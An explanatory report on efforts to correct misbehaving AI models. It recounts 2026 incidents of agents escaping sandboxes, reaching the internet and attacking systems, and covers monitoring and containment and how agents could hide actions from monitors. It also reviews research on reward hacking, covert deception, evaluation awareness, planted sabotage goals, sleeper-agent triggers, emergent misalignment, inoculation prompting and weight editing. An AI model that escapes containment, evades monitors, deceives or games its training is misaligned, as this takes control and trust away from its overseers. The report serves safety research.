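Shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI reported a test based on the July attack (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It put the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model whose agents had played a smaller part in the July attack, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Both models were tested without their production safeguards.

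This is the closest thing to a before-and-after figure for a change to OpenAI's models, but it compares two different models. OpenAI credited Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects, from changes in pre-training to more careful scoring in reinforcement learning, and many of its methods were in development well before July. As with GPT-5's sycophancy training, isolating the effect would require a version of Astra trained without the new methods. A score of zero also doesn't rule out occasional attempts. If a model makes none in 100 tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Astra may also have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

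The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported a result that points the other way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested a pre-release version of Astra entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's filters for hacking turned off. It counted how often a model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) without being asked to and against targets outside the task. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

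This compares two models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't test a correction either. One difference is that Astra is much better at hacking. If two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but one nearly always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in five, they will complete attacks in about 30% and 6% of runs despite being equally willing to try. The institute's figures show that OpenAI's score of zero doesn't carry over to every situation, but not that the new training failed, because nobody knows how Astra would have behaved without it.

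### Anthropic's repairs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests in an outside company's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that allowed internet access.

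Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response, which mostly changed the models' surroundings. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks them before they run and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests into better-isolated sandboxes. It paused the higher-risk parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks, then added a similar classifier there, adapted so that training would not reward models for evading it.

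Outside testers now have to seal off their sandboxes, check that each task can be solved, and tell the model what it may and may not do. They are supposed to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, the instructions wrongly said there was no internet access, which may have led the models to treat real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic is rerunning the models with specific changes to the test environment, which could show how much the wording mattered. It has not published rates of escape attempts before and after any of these measures.

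Anthropic had made its main repairs to training earlier in the year. In February it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding more and more disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic rolled back three days of training to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks that had caused them. Rolling back avoided the difficulty of training the habits out. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It allowed the flagged tasks back only after they had been fixed.

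Anthropic thinks these repairs are a major reason its released models are unlikely to seek rewards in more dangerous ways. It tested part of this idea in reverse, by further training a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training tasks that models could cheat on. Researchers then put the model in simulations based partly on the attack on Hugging Face and on the UK AI Security Institute's incidents. It broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. Neither the same model without the extra training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

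Because the researchers compared one model before and after the training, this is better evidence of a cause than OpenAI's finding that cheating rose during a training run. But the experiment used a higher share of faulty tasks than ordinary training, which mixes them with many sound ones. It also shows how to create the fault, not how to remove it. Anthropic wrote that training designed to improve alignment can substantially reduce reward hacking, but gave no figure in its post.

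### OpenAI's second pause

An OpenAI agent got past its restrictions again on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused training of its most capable models.

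The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed a separate set of incidents on US government websites. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported that in one of these incidents, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere, which went beyond their instructions. These incidents happened over the summer, so they provide little evidence of whether the August measures worked, and the escape on 20 September is more informative.

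The incident could mean that the August measures had not corrected the models' disposition, since at least one research model still went beyond its limits when it found an opening. But OpenAI did not say whether this model had received any of the new training, and it did not publish the rate of attempts before or after the August measures. A single incident can't show whether attempts had become rarer. If the rate had fallen from one session in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a company running a million sessions would still see ten attempts.

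OpenAI could reply that most of the measures were meant to contain the models, and that detection worked. Its response did improve. In July, agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alert led staff to them. In September, OpenAI began its pause on the day of the incident, judging by its later statement that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. Containment was less successful. OpenAI had said in August that its new controls were designed so that one compromised service could not by itself open a way to the internet, but in September a configuration error was enough to do so. OpenAI had also promised to change how it trained its models, so it is fair to judge it on their disposition too.

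GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model OpenAI had called its most aligned, provides better evidence on that point. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had cancelled its October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The tests therefore worked as a release check, which OpenAI lacked for sycophancy in April 2025. But whatever made the earlier model score well had not carried over reliably. Without a failure rate for each version on the same test, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor or faced a stricter standard.

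OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and explained why on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had moved training and testing of its most advanced models into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out. They succeeded in several ways, escaping sandboxes, reaching the live internet and communicating between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted OpenAI's conclusion that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. That is a modest claim about containment. OpenAI's reported reasons for resuming did not include a drop in how often its models try to escape, or a corrected version of GPT-6.1 Astra.

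The case for containment depends on monitors detecting what agents do. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

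## Does further training remove a known failure?

OpenAI and Anthropic published almost no figures showing whether changes in training made their agents behave better. Researchers have measured the effects of such changes more thoroughly in models that are not part of a product. Further training can make a known failure much rarer, but the failure sometimes returns when a prompt resembles the material that caused it.

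### How developers train a failure away

Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly, then abandons its answer when the user objects. To train this habit out, a developer first collects conversations where it occurs, then chooses a target for each one, which is the reply the chatbot should have given. A person can write the target, but often the chatbot can produce it, for example when the developer repeats the question without the objection.

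Fine-tuning on these targets makes the model more likely to produce them. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same conversation, one good and one bad, and makes the good reply more likely relative to the bad one.

Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents devised training fixes for ten kinds of failure, give an example of such a recipe. The model answers a question, and a scripted user objects. The model then writes two replies, one under a system prompt that makes it keep its answer and one under a prompt that makes it give way. Training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

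$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_{\text{yield}}}{r_{\text{firm}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{firm}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives the reply that keeps the answer, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it. $r_{\text{yield}}$ is the same ratio for the reply that gives way. $\beta$, which is 0.1 in this recipe, controls how far training moves the model from the original. The two models start out identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the firm reply and halves that of the yielding reply, the loss falls to about 0.63.

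Preference optimisation can make a failure worse. One human researcher in the same study avoided it because, in an earlier experiment, it had moved a model's behaviour in the wrong direction, cutting its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The last step is therefore to test the new model, both on the failure and on everything else it is supposed to do.

### Ten failures in small models

Chen and colleagues ran this process on five small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, so their main results are about research models. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, made-up claims, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to carry out harmful requests). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a fix, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a powerful AI chip,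 and received scores from a separate evaluator. The rules banned agents from copying a stronger model's answers into the training data.

The evaluator measured how much of the possible improvement a fix achieved on each benchmark:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

On one test of whether answers stick to a source document, the untrained model scored 0.577 out of 1. A fix that raised this to 0.80 would close $(0.80 - 0.577)/(1 - 0.577)$, or about 53%, of the gap to a perfect score. On this measure, 0 means no improvement and a negative value means the fix lowered the score.

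Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. If a fix closes 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.40, but the geometric mean is $(0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.1)^{1/3}$, or about 0.31, because the weak result lowers it more. If a fix leaves even one benchmark unimproved, it scores zero. This discourages agents from specialising in one benchmark. When the researchers let agents optimise a single benchmark, the resulting fix did not generalise.

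For all ten failures, the best fix beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the benchmarks the agents were optimising, the best fix for deception closed 82% of the gap, while two runs against sycophancy closed only 23% and 29%, far short of removing the failure.

The researchers also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model audits another. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generates a situation that might bring out the failure and holds a conversation of one, three or five turns with the target model. The same type of model then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every failure and length of conversation. The audit is a more independent test than the unseen benchmark, because Chen and colleagues had used that benchmark to choose which fixes to audit. But Claude models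 designed the fixes, ran the audits and judged them, so they may all miss problems that a human auditor would catch.

The fixes probably weakened other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions, but their tests were so small that a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell after all ten of the best fixes, and by 9.5 to 12 points after five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but if the fixes had no real effect, the chance that all ten scores would fall is roughly one in a thousand, or somewhat higher because several fixes started from the same untrained model. The fix for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Many developers would refuse to release an update with losses this large.

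For comparison, 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose fixes for seven of the failures. The agents' best fix beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best fix was the best of about 150. The result shows the value of making many cheap attempts, at about $4 an hour per agent, more than it shows that the agents had better ideas.

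A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. Others used training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the reported fixes came from these attempts, but a developer who automated this work would need similar checks.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

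The same researchers also tried the method on a model much closer to a commercial product. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial training on good behaviour, but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. After training on it, the checkpoint had an alignment score of 65% in Petri audits covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

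This is a striking result for so little data, but it comes from an unreleased checkpoint. The 65% also probably overstates the improvement, since the search optimized for the Petri score and the researchers reported the best of many attempts. More seriously, Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An early checkpoint normally goes through much more training, so a developer would need to know this before relying on the method.

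### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran a small test of persistence. They were trying to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained experimental versions of o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models then in use, to read and reason about a set of rules before acting (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). One rule forbade covert actions and strategic deception, and another required the model to report any breach.

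The training covered a narrow range of situations. The test covered more than 180 others, which different researchers had built using different methods.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use | 31.4% | 14.2% |
| Runs in which o3 mentioned being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% |
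| Runs in which o4-mini mentioned being tested | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell by about 97% in the purpose-built tests, but deception fell by only 55% in the realistic conversations. OpenAI warned that it had measured the two differently and said it did not fully understand why deception fell less. But the realistic conversations are a better guide to what users would experience, and almost half of the deception in them remained after training.

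Evaluation awareness may explain part of the difference. The researchers edited o3's written reasoning and found that it acted covertly more often when they removed thoughts about being tested, and less often when they added such thoughts. Based on the figures in the table, this effect could account for at most about 4.5 points of o3's 12.6-point fall, even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in every run where it mentioned a test. For o4-mini, the limit is about 5.5 points out of 8.4.

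A model can also react to a test without mentioning it, which these limits don't cover. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment in which further training on documents about test design made models score as safer, although they never mentioned being tested. The training against covert actions probably had a real effect, but nobody knows how much of the 97% would carry over to ordinary use.

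Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the corrected o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8% after more training in skills such as coding. This was still far below the original 8.7%, so most of the correction survived. But the rate had more than doubled, and a commercial model may go through many rounds of such training.

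Apollo Research also describes a harder case, in which researchers first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the same correction. The correction largely suppressed the goal, but determined testers could still find situations in which the model pursued it. The researchers had not trained the model to resist correction, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that does resist.

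### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Training a model on one narrow subject can make it misbehave on many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned experimental copies of GPT-4o on bad answers in a single field, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance. The copies then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, when someone asked the copy trained on car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

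Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pre-training, some of them malicious, and that training on bad answers makes it more likely to imitate the malicious ones. This explanation is still disputed, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

The misalignment seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous response. A similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though health advice is unrelated to code.

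However, after retraining, the health-advice version was still more likely to write insecure code than the version retrained on secure code. The unrelated examples had stopped the misbehaviour from spreading but had not fully repaired the original fault. A developer who tested only for malicious answers would have missed the remaining fault. Wang and colleagues cautioned that light retraining may not fix other types of misalignment.

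Even for this type, the speed of recovery may be partly an artifact of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a research model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model recovered after about 40 safe examples and stayed well behaved even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. This was a small study of one model, so it doesn't overturn the OpenAI result, but it suggests that developers should check whether a correction depends on a superficial feature such as length.

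### Failures that remain behind a trigger

Standard tests for emergent misalignment use general questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also tested questions that resemble the training that caused the fault. They trained GPT-4o on 80% normal recipes and 20% fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said that they were bored on a fishing trip.

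Dubiński and colleagues also tested retraining as a repair by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. The retrained model's rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions was close to zero. When it was told in the system prompt to format its answer like computer code, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, whereas the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

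That is still a low rate, and the retraining clearly helped. Putting good examples into the same training set as the insecure code worked much worse. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, the model again gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned under the coding prompt. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the exact rates can change substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers, but a change of judge is unlikely to explain the gap between almost zero and 22.3%.

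Safety training can fail to remove a hidden fault that was deliberately planted in a model. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, this behaviour could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on prompts designed to provoke it. In some cases, training on those prompts taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they only appeared safer.

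*Sleeper Agents* left open whether this would happen if no one planted the fault. Work by Dubiński and colleagues suggests that it can. They never trained their models to respond to a trigger, but the models learned one from the subject or format of the bad examples. The experiments are artificial, since they used large amounts of deliberately bad data, but harmful examples in a commercial training set would also be mixed with many good ones.

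### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit the damage when a developer knows that training material may teach a bad habit but can't remove all of that material. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model can then produce the behaviour by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to adopt the behaviour as its normal way of responding. The developer removes the instruction before people use the model.

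The method works well on standard tests. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), research models trained on insecure code with this method rarely misbehaved by default. But a system prompt such as "You are evil", or even "You write insecure code", easily brought the behaviour back. The method also depends on finding a suitable instruction. Earlier work had found that weaker instructions give less protection, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the instructions often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour in the original model, perhaps because it refused harmful requests.

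Harmless instructions can also bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that led it to identify as Hitler when a question used a particular format. When they asked the model its name, it said Hitler in 31% of answers. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", a method called inoculation. In nine of ten attempts, this suppressed the persona as long as the model had no system prompt. When they restored the training instruction, the model gave Hitler's name almost 100% of the time. Some of the repaired models also claimed to be Hitler under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

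In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4.1 models that had been inoculated against insecure code and instructed them to tell it like it is, not worry about offending people and match the tone of a post. This closely resembles the lines xAI deleted from Grok's instructions in July 2025. The instruction caused especially high rates of misalignment in the inoculated models, but not in the original GPT-4.1. Developers change the system prompts of deployed systems often, so a correction could pass its tests and then fail months later, when someone edits the prompt for an unrelated reason.

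A developer might be able to search in advance for prompts that bring a behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to do this if it put the model into an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording did. The finding is a correlation, tested on only two behaviours in two sizes of one research model, Qwen2.5.

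The evidence closest to a product comes from Anthropic, which, according to Dubiński and colleagues, has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models and found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own responses, which may make inoculation prompting safer. When Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, harmless instructions no longer caused misalignment. The original training instruction still caused it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from another model. They used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so they could not show whether Anthropic's released models have the same weakness.

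### When training strengthens the failure

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to different versions of a question. A developer might ask for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, ask again as a user who thinks the answer is 14, and then train the model to answer the second question as it answered the first. This needs no human-written answers, and it can correct sycophancy well if the model's usual answer is right. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the best fix for deception used a version of this method that trained the model towards its own honest answers.

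Consistency training can make a fault worse if the model's usual answer is already bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven forms of this training at the UK AI Security Institute. They first gave open research models one of four faults, then applied the training. The table shows two of the methods, one that matches the model's answers and one that matches its internal activity. A negative number means the fault became less common.

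| Fault | Matching answers: change in percentage points | Matching internal activity: change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in data | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that pressure for consistency removes erratic faults but not stable ones. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many ways, whereas their sycophantic models nearly always followed the same pattern of validation and praise.

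They also show mathematically how a fault can become more common when training keeps the highest-scoring of several answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than the honest ones. If training keeps the best of three answers, the kept answer will be sycophantic whenever at least one of the three is, which happens $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%, of the time. If sycophantic answers always score lower, the kept answer will be sycophantic only when all three are, which happens $0.3^3$, or about 3%, of the time.

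In the experiments, however, scores were usually only weakly related to misbehaviour, so this can't explain most of the results. Retraining a model on its own answers without any selection reduced reward hacking and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Africa and Mani conclude that this retraining accounts for most of the improvement, while the selection and scoring steps make sycophancy worse. They say a full explanation is still missing.

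The danger may be smaller for chatbots that people already use. Across the methods that train on generated answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the version with ordinary post-training. All the faults were artificial, and Africa and Mani don't know how well they represent faults that arise by themselves. As a side effect, the training raised the average score on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

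## Can a fault or a piece of knowledge be removed by editing the weights?

In weight editing, an engineer calculates a change to a small part of a model's weights. Retraining, by contrast, changes many weights, and nobody chooses which ones. Researchers have tested weight editing on research models and on copies of open-weight models. None of the results below comes from a product in use.

### How ROME locates and changes a fact

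*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The researchers first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a research model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact. Causal tracing, the technique they used, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model answers "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the model usually no longer gives that answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores the model's original internal activity at one layer and one word. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activity carried information about the fact.

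Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring layer 15's activity at the end of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part that processes each word separately. Attention, the part that moves information between words, contributed much less at that position.

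Meng and colleagues therefore treated part of an MLP as a store of keys and values, both of which are lists of numbers. A key represents a subject, such as the Space Needle. Multiplying the key by the layer's matrix of weights, $W$, gives a value, which represents what the model has learned about that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes the subject's key, $k_*$, and a new value, $v_*$. The key is the average of the layer's activity over 50 short random texts that end with "Space Needle". ROME finds the new value by adjusting a list of numbers until the model predicts "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".

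ROME then calculates the new weights:

$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys the layer already handles, estimated from Wikipedia text. The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the new value and the current one. The formula closes this gap completely while changing the layer's outputs for existing keys as little as possible overall.

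In a real model the lists contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to see what happens. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged. The edit should make the key $(1,0)$ return $(0,1)$. The gap is $(-1,1)$ and the denominator is 1, so:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

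The edited key now returns $(0,1)$, as intended, and the key $(0,1)$ still returns itself. But the neighbouring key $(0.8, 0.6)$, which used to return itself, now returns $(0, 1.4)$. It overlaps with the edited key by 0.8, so it receives 80% of the change.

ROME can protect such a neighbour if it is common, but only by harming something else. Suppose the layer receives keys in the neighbour's direction so often that $C$ becomes $\begin{pmatrix}6.76&4.32\\4.32&4.24\end{pmatrix}$. The same edit now moves the neighbour only to about $(0.61, 0.79)$, or 19% of the change, but the key $(0,1)$, which the first version did not change, now returns about $(1.02, -0.02)$. The damage has moved from a common key to a rare one, so a test of common questions would miss it.

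On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer succeeded almost as often, at 99.6%. Meng and colleagues then built a harder test from false statements that the model would not have seen in training. They report that ROME's edits carried over to rewordings and stayed specific to the subject, whereas other methods sacrificed one for the other.

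### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced ROME's successor, MEMIT, which edits many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a research model with 6 billion weights, MEMIT changes six layers. It first calculates what the activity at the last of these layers should be for each new fact. The earliest layer then supplies a sixth of the required change, the next supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on. This way, no single layer has to change much.

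MEMIT also finds the best compromise between the new facts and the old ones, whereas ROME forces the edited key to return exactly the new value (*A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, 2024). In the two-number example, with $C$ the identity and only one layer to edit, MEMIT would make the edited key return $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway to the target, and would move the neighbour half as far as ROME does.

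MEMIT's developers reported that it could handle 100 times as many edits as other approaches. Making 10,000 edits to GPT-J takes about nine hours, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). But each edit covers only one direction of a fact. An engineer who changes what follows "Tim Cook is CEO of" has to make a separate edit for "The CEO of Apple is".

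*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects existing knowledge more strongly by keeping only the part of MEMIT's change that lies in directions the existing keys do not use. If $(0,1)$ were the only existing key in the example, AlphaEdit could change the response to $(1,0)$ freely. If $(0.8,0.6)$ were also in use, the two keys would cover every available direction and AlphaEdit could change nothing. Real layers have far more directions, many of them hardly used, so some change is usually possible. But the protection covers only keys that appear in the sample of text used to compute $C$.

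### Do edits carry over to other languages and stay away from other facts?

An edit has to change the model's answer however a question about the fact is worded, without changing its answers about other facts. Asking the question in another language is a demanding test of the first requirement. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, using English and tested the edits in five languages. The table shows how often the new answer became more probable than the old one.

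| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 51% | 73% | 50% | 47% | 34% |
| MEMIT | 5% | 13% | 7% | 9% | 1% |
| AlphaEdit | 97% | 90% | 59% | 54% | 58% |

AlphaEdit worked well in English and German but much less well in the other languages. The measure is also lenient, because the model only has to rank the new answer above the old one, not give it. A model that had barely learned the fact in Hindi might do that without any edit.

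The low English scores for ROME and MEMIT are surprising given the earlier results, but Verma and colleagues used a different model. They also edited MEMIT's facts in batches at layers 16 to 20, whereas *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* used layers 5 to 10 for a LLaMA model. The low scores show that a method that succeeds on one model can do poorly on another, but they don't refute the original experiments.

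The toy example, where the neighbour received 80% of the change because its key overlapped with the edited one, helps explain the gap between languages. Verma and colleagues measured the same quantity between an English key and its translation, and found that it peaked at about 40% for German and stayed below 8% for Hindi and Urdu. Even a perfect overlap would not be enough, because the change needed in another language points largely in a different direction from the English one. Extra training to align the languages increased the overlap, but it only partly improved the edits, and the model lost some of its other abilities. A developer who corrects a false claim in English would have to check the correction in every language the product supports, and probably make separate edits for several of them.

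Similar wording causes the opposite problem, in which an edit changes facts it should leave alone. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, made edits with AlphaEdit and then tested similarly and differently worded prompts about other subjects. If the edit was to "The Space Needle is in the city of", a similarly worded prompt would be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and a differently worded one might be "To see the Eiffel Tower, fly to".

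The model's most likely answer changed for 56.6% of the similarly worded prompts and 49.3% of the differently worded ones. This difference supports the idea that edits spread through shared words. The second figure is more worrying, because an edit to one fact should change almost none of these answers. Near ties can't explain the changes, since roughly half of the probability among the 20 likeliest words moved to different words. The answers that the edits were meant to insert appeared among those 20 words for only about 2% of the prompts, so the edits had mostly disturbed the model's other answers without replacing them with the new fact.

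### Damage from many successive edits

A developer would discover errors over months and correct them one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) simulated this by editing facts in GPT-J one at a time, using 2,000 facts for the MEMIT test. As the edits accumulated, both ROME and MEMIT increasingly altered neighbouring facts. The model also lost some earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT. With ROME, a single edit could suddenly disable the model. In one audit, ethical and topical drift appeared after ten ROME edits.

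A developer might avoid some of this by keeping the original weights and reapplying every correction in one batch whenever a new one is added. Nine hours for 10,000 edits would be practical. But the batch has to succeed, and in Verma and colleagues' test, MEMIT's batches mostly failed even in English.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

Edits to middle layers worked, but causal tracing, the original reason for choosing those layers, barely helped predict how well an edit to a given fact would work in GPT-J. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts and edited each at several layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts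 that tracing had placed there.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. The last layer therefore probably accounts for much of the 94.7%, and there was little other variation for tracing to explain. The result also counts against the view that an engineer must edit a fact where it is stored, since almost any layer would do. To give tracing a better chance, the researchers designed an editing task as similar to it as possible, with the same noise in the prompt. Tracing results were then related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

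Researchers who edit facts have largely adapted to this. Verma and colleagues describe the edited layer as where a method writes, not necessarily where the model stores the fact. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tried ROME on moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, skipped causal tracing and used a default layer.

In *From Latents to Wires*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the components that produce an unwanted output as the model runs, wherever the underlying knowledge may be. To test this, they planted a fault in Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model, by training only eight small units in layer 30. A secret phrase then made the model say that two different strings were identical. Using their search, they switched off nine components, all in layer 30, and the fault disappeared. After switching components back on where they could, they found that disabling just one of the eight trained units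 was enough to remove the fault.

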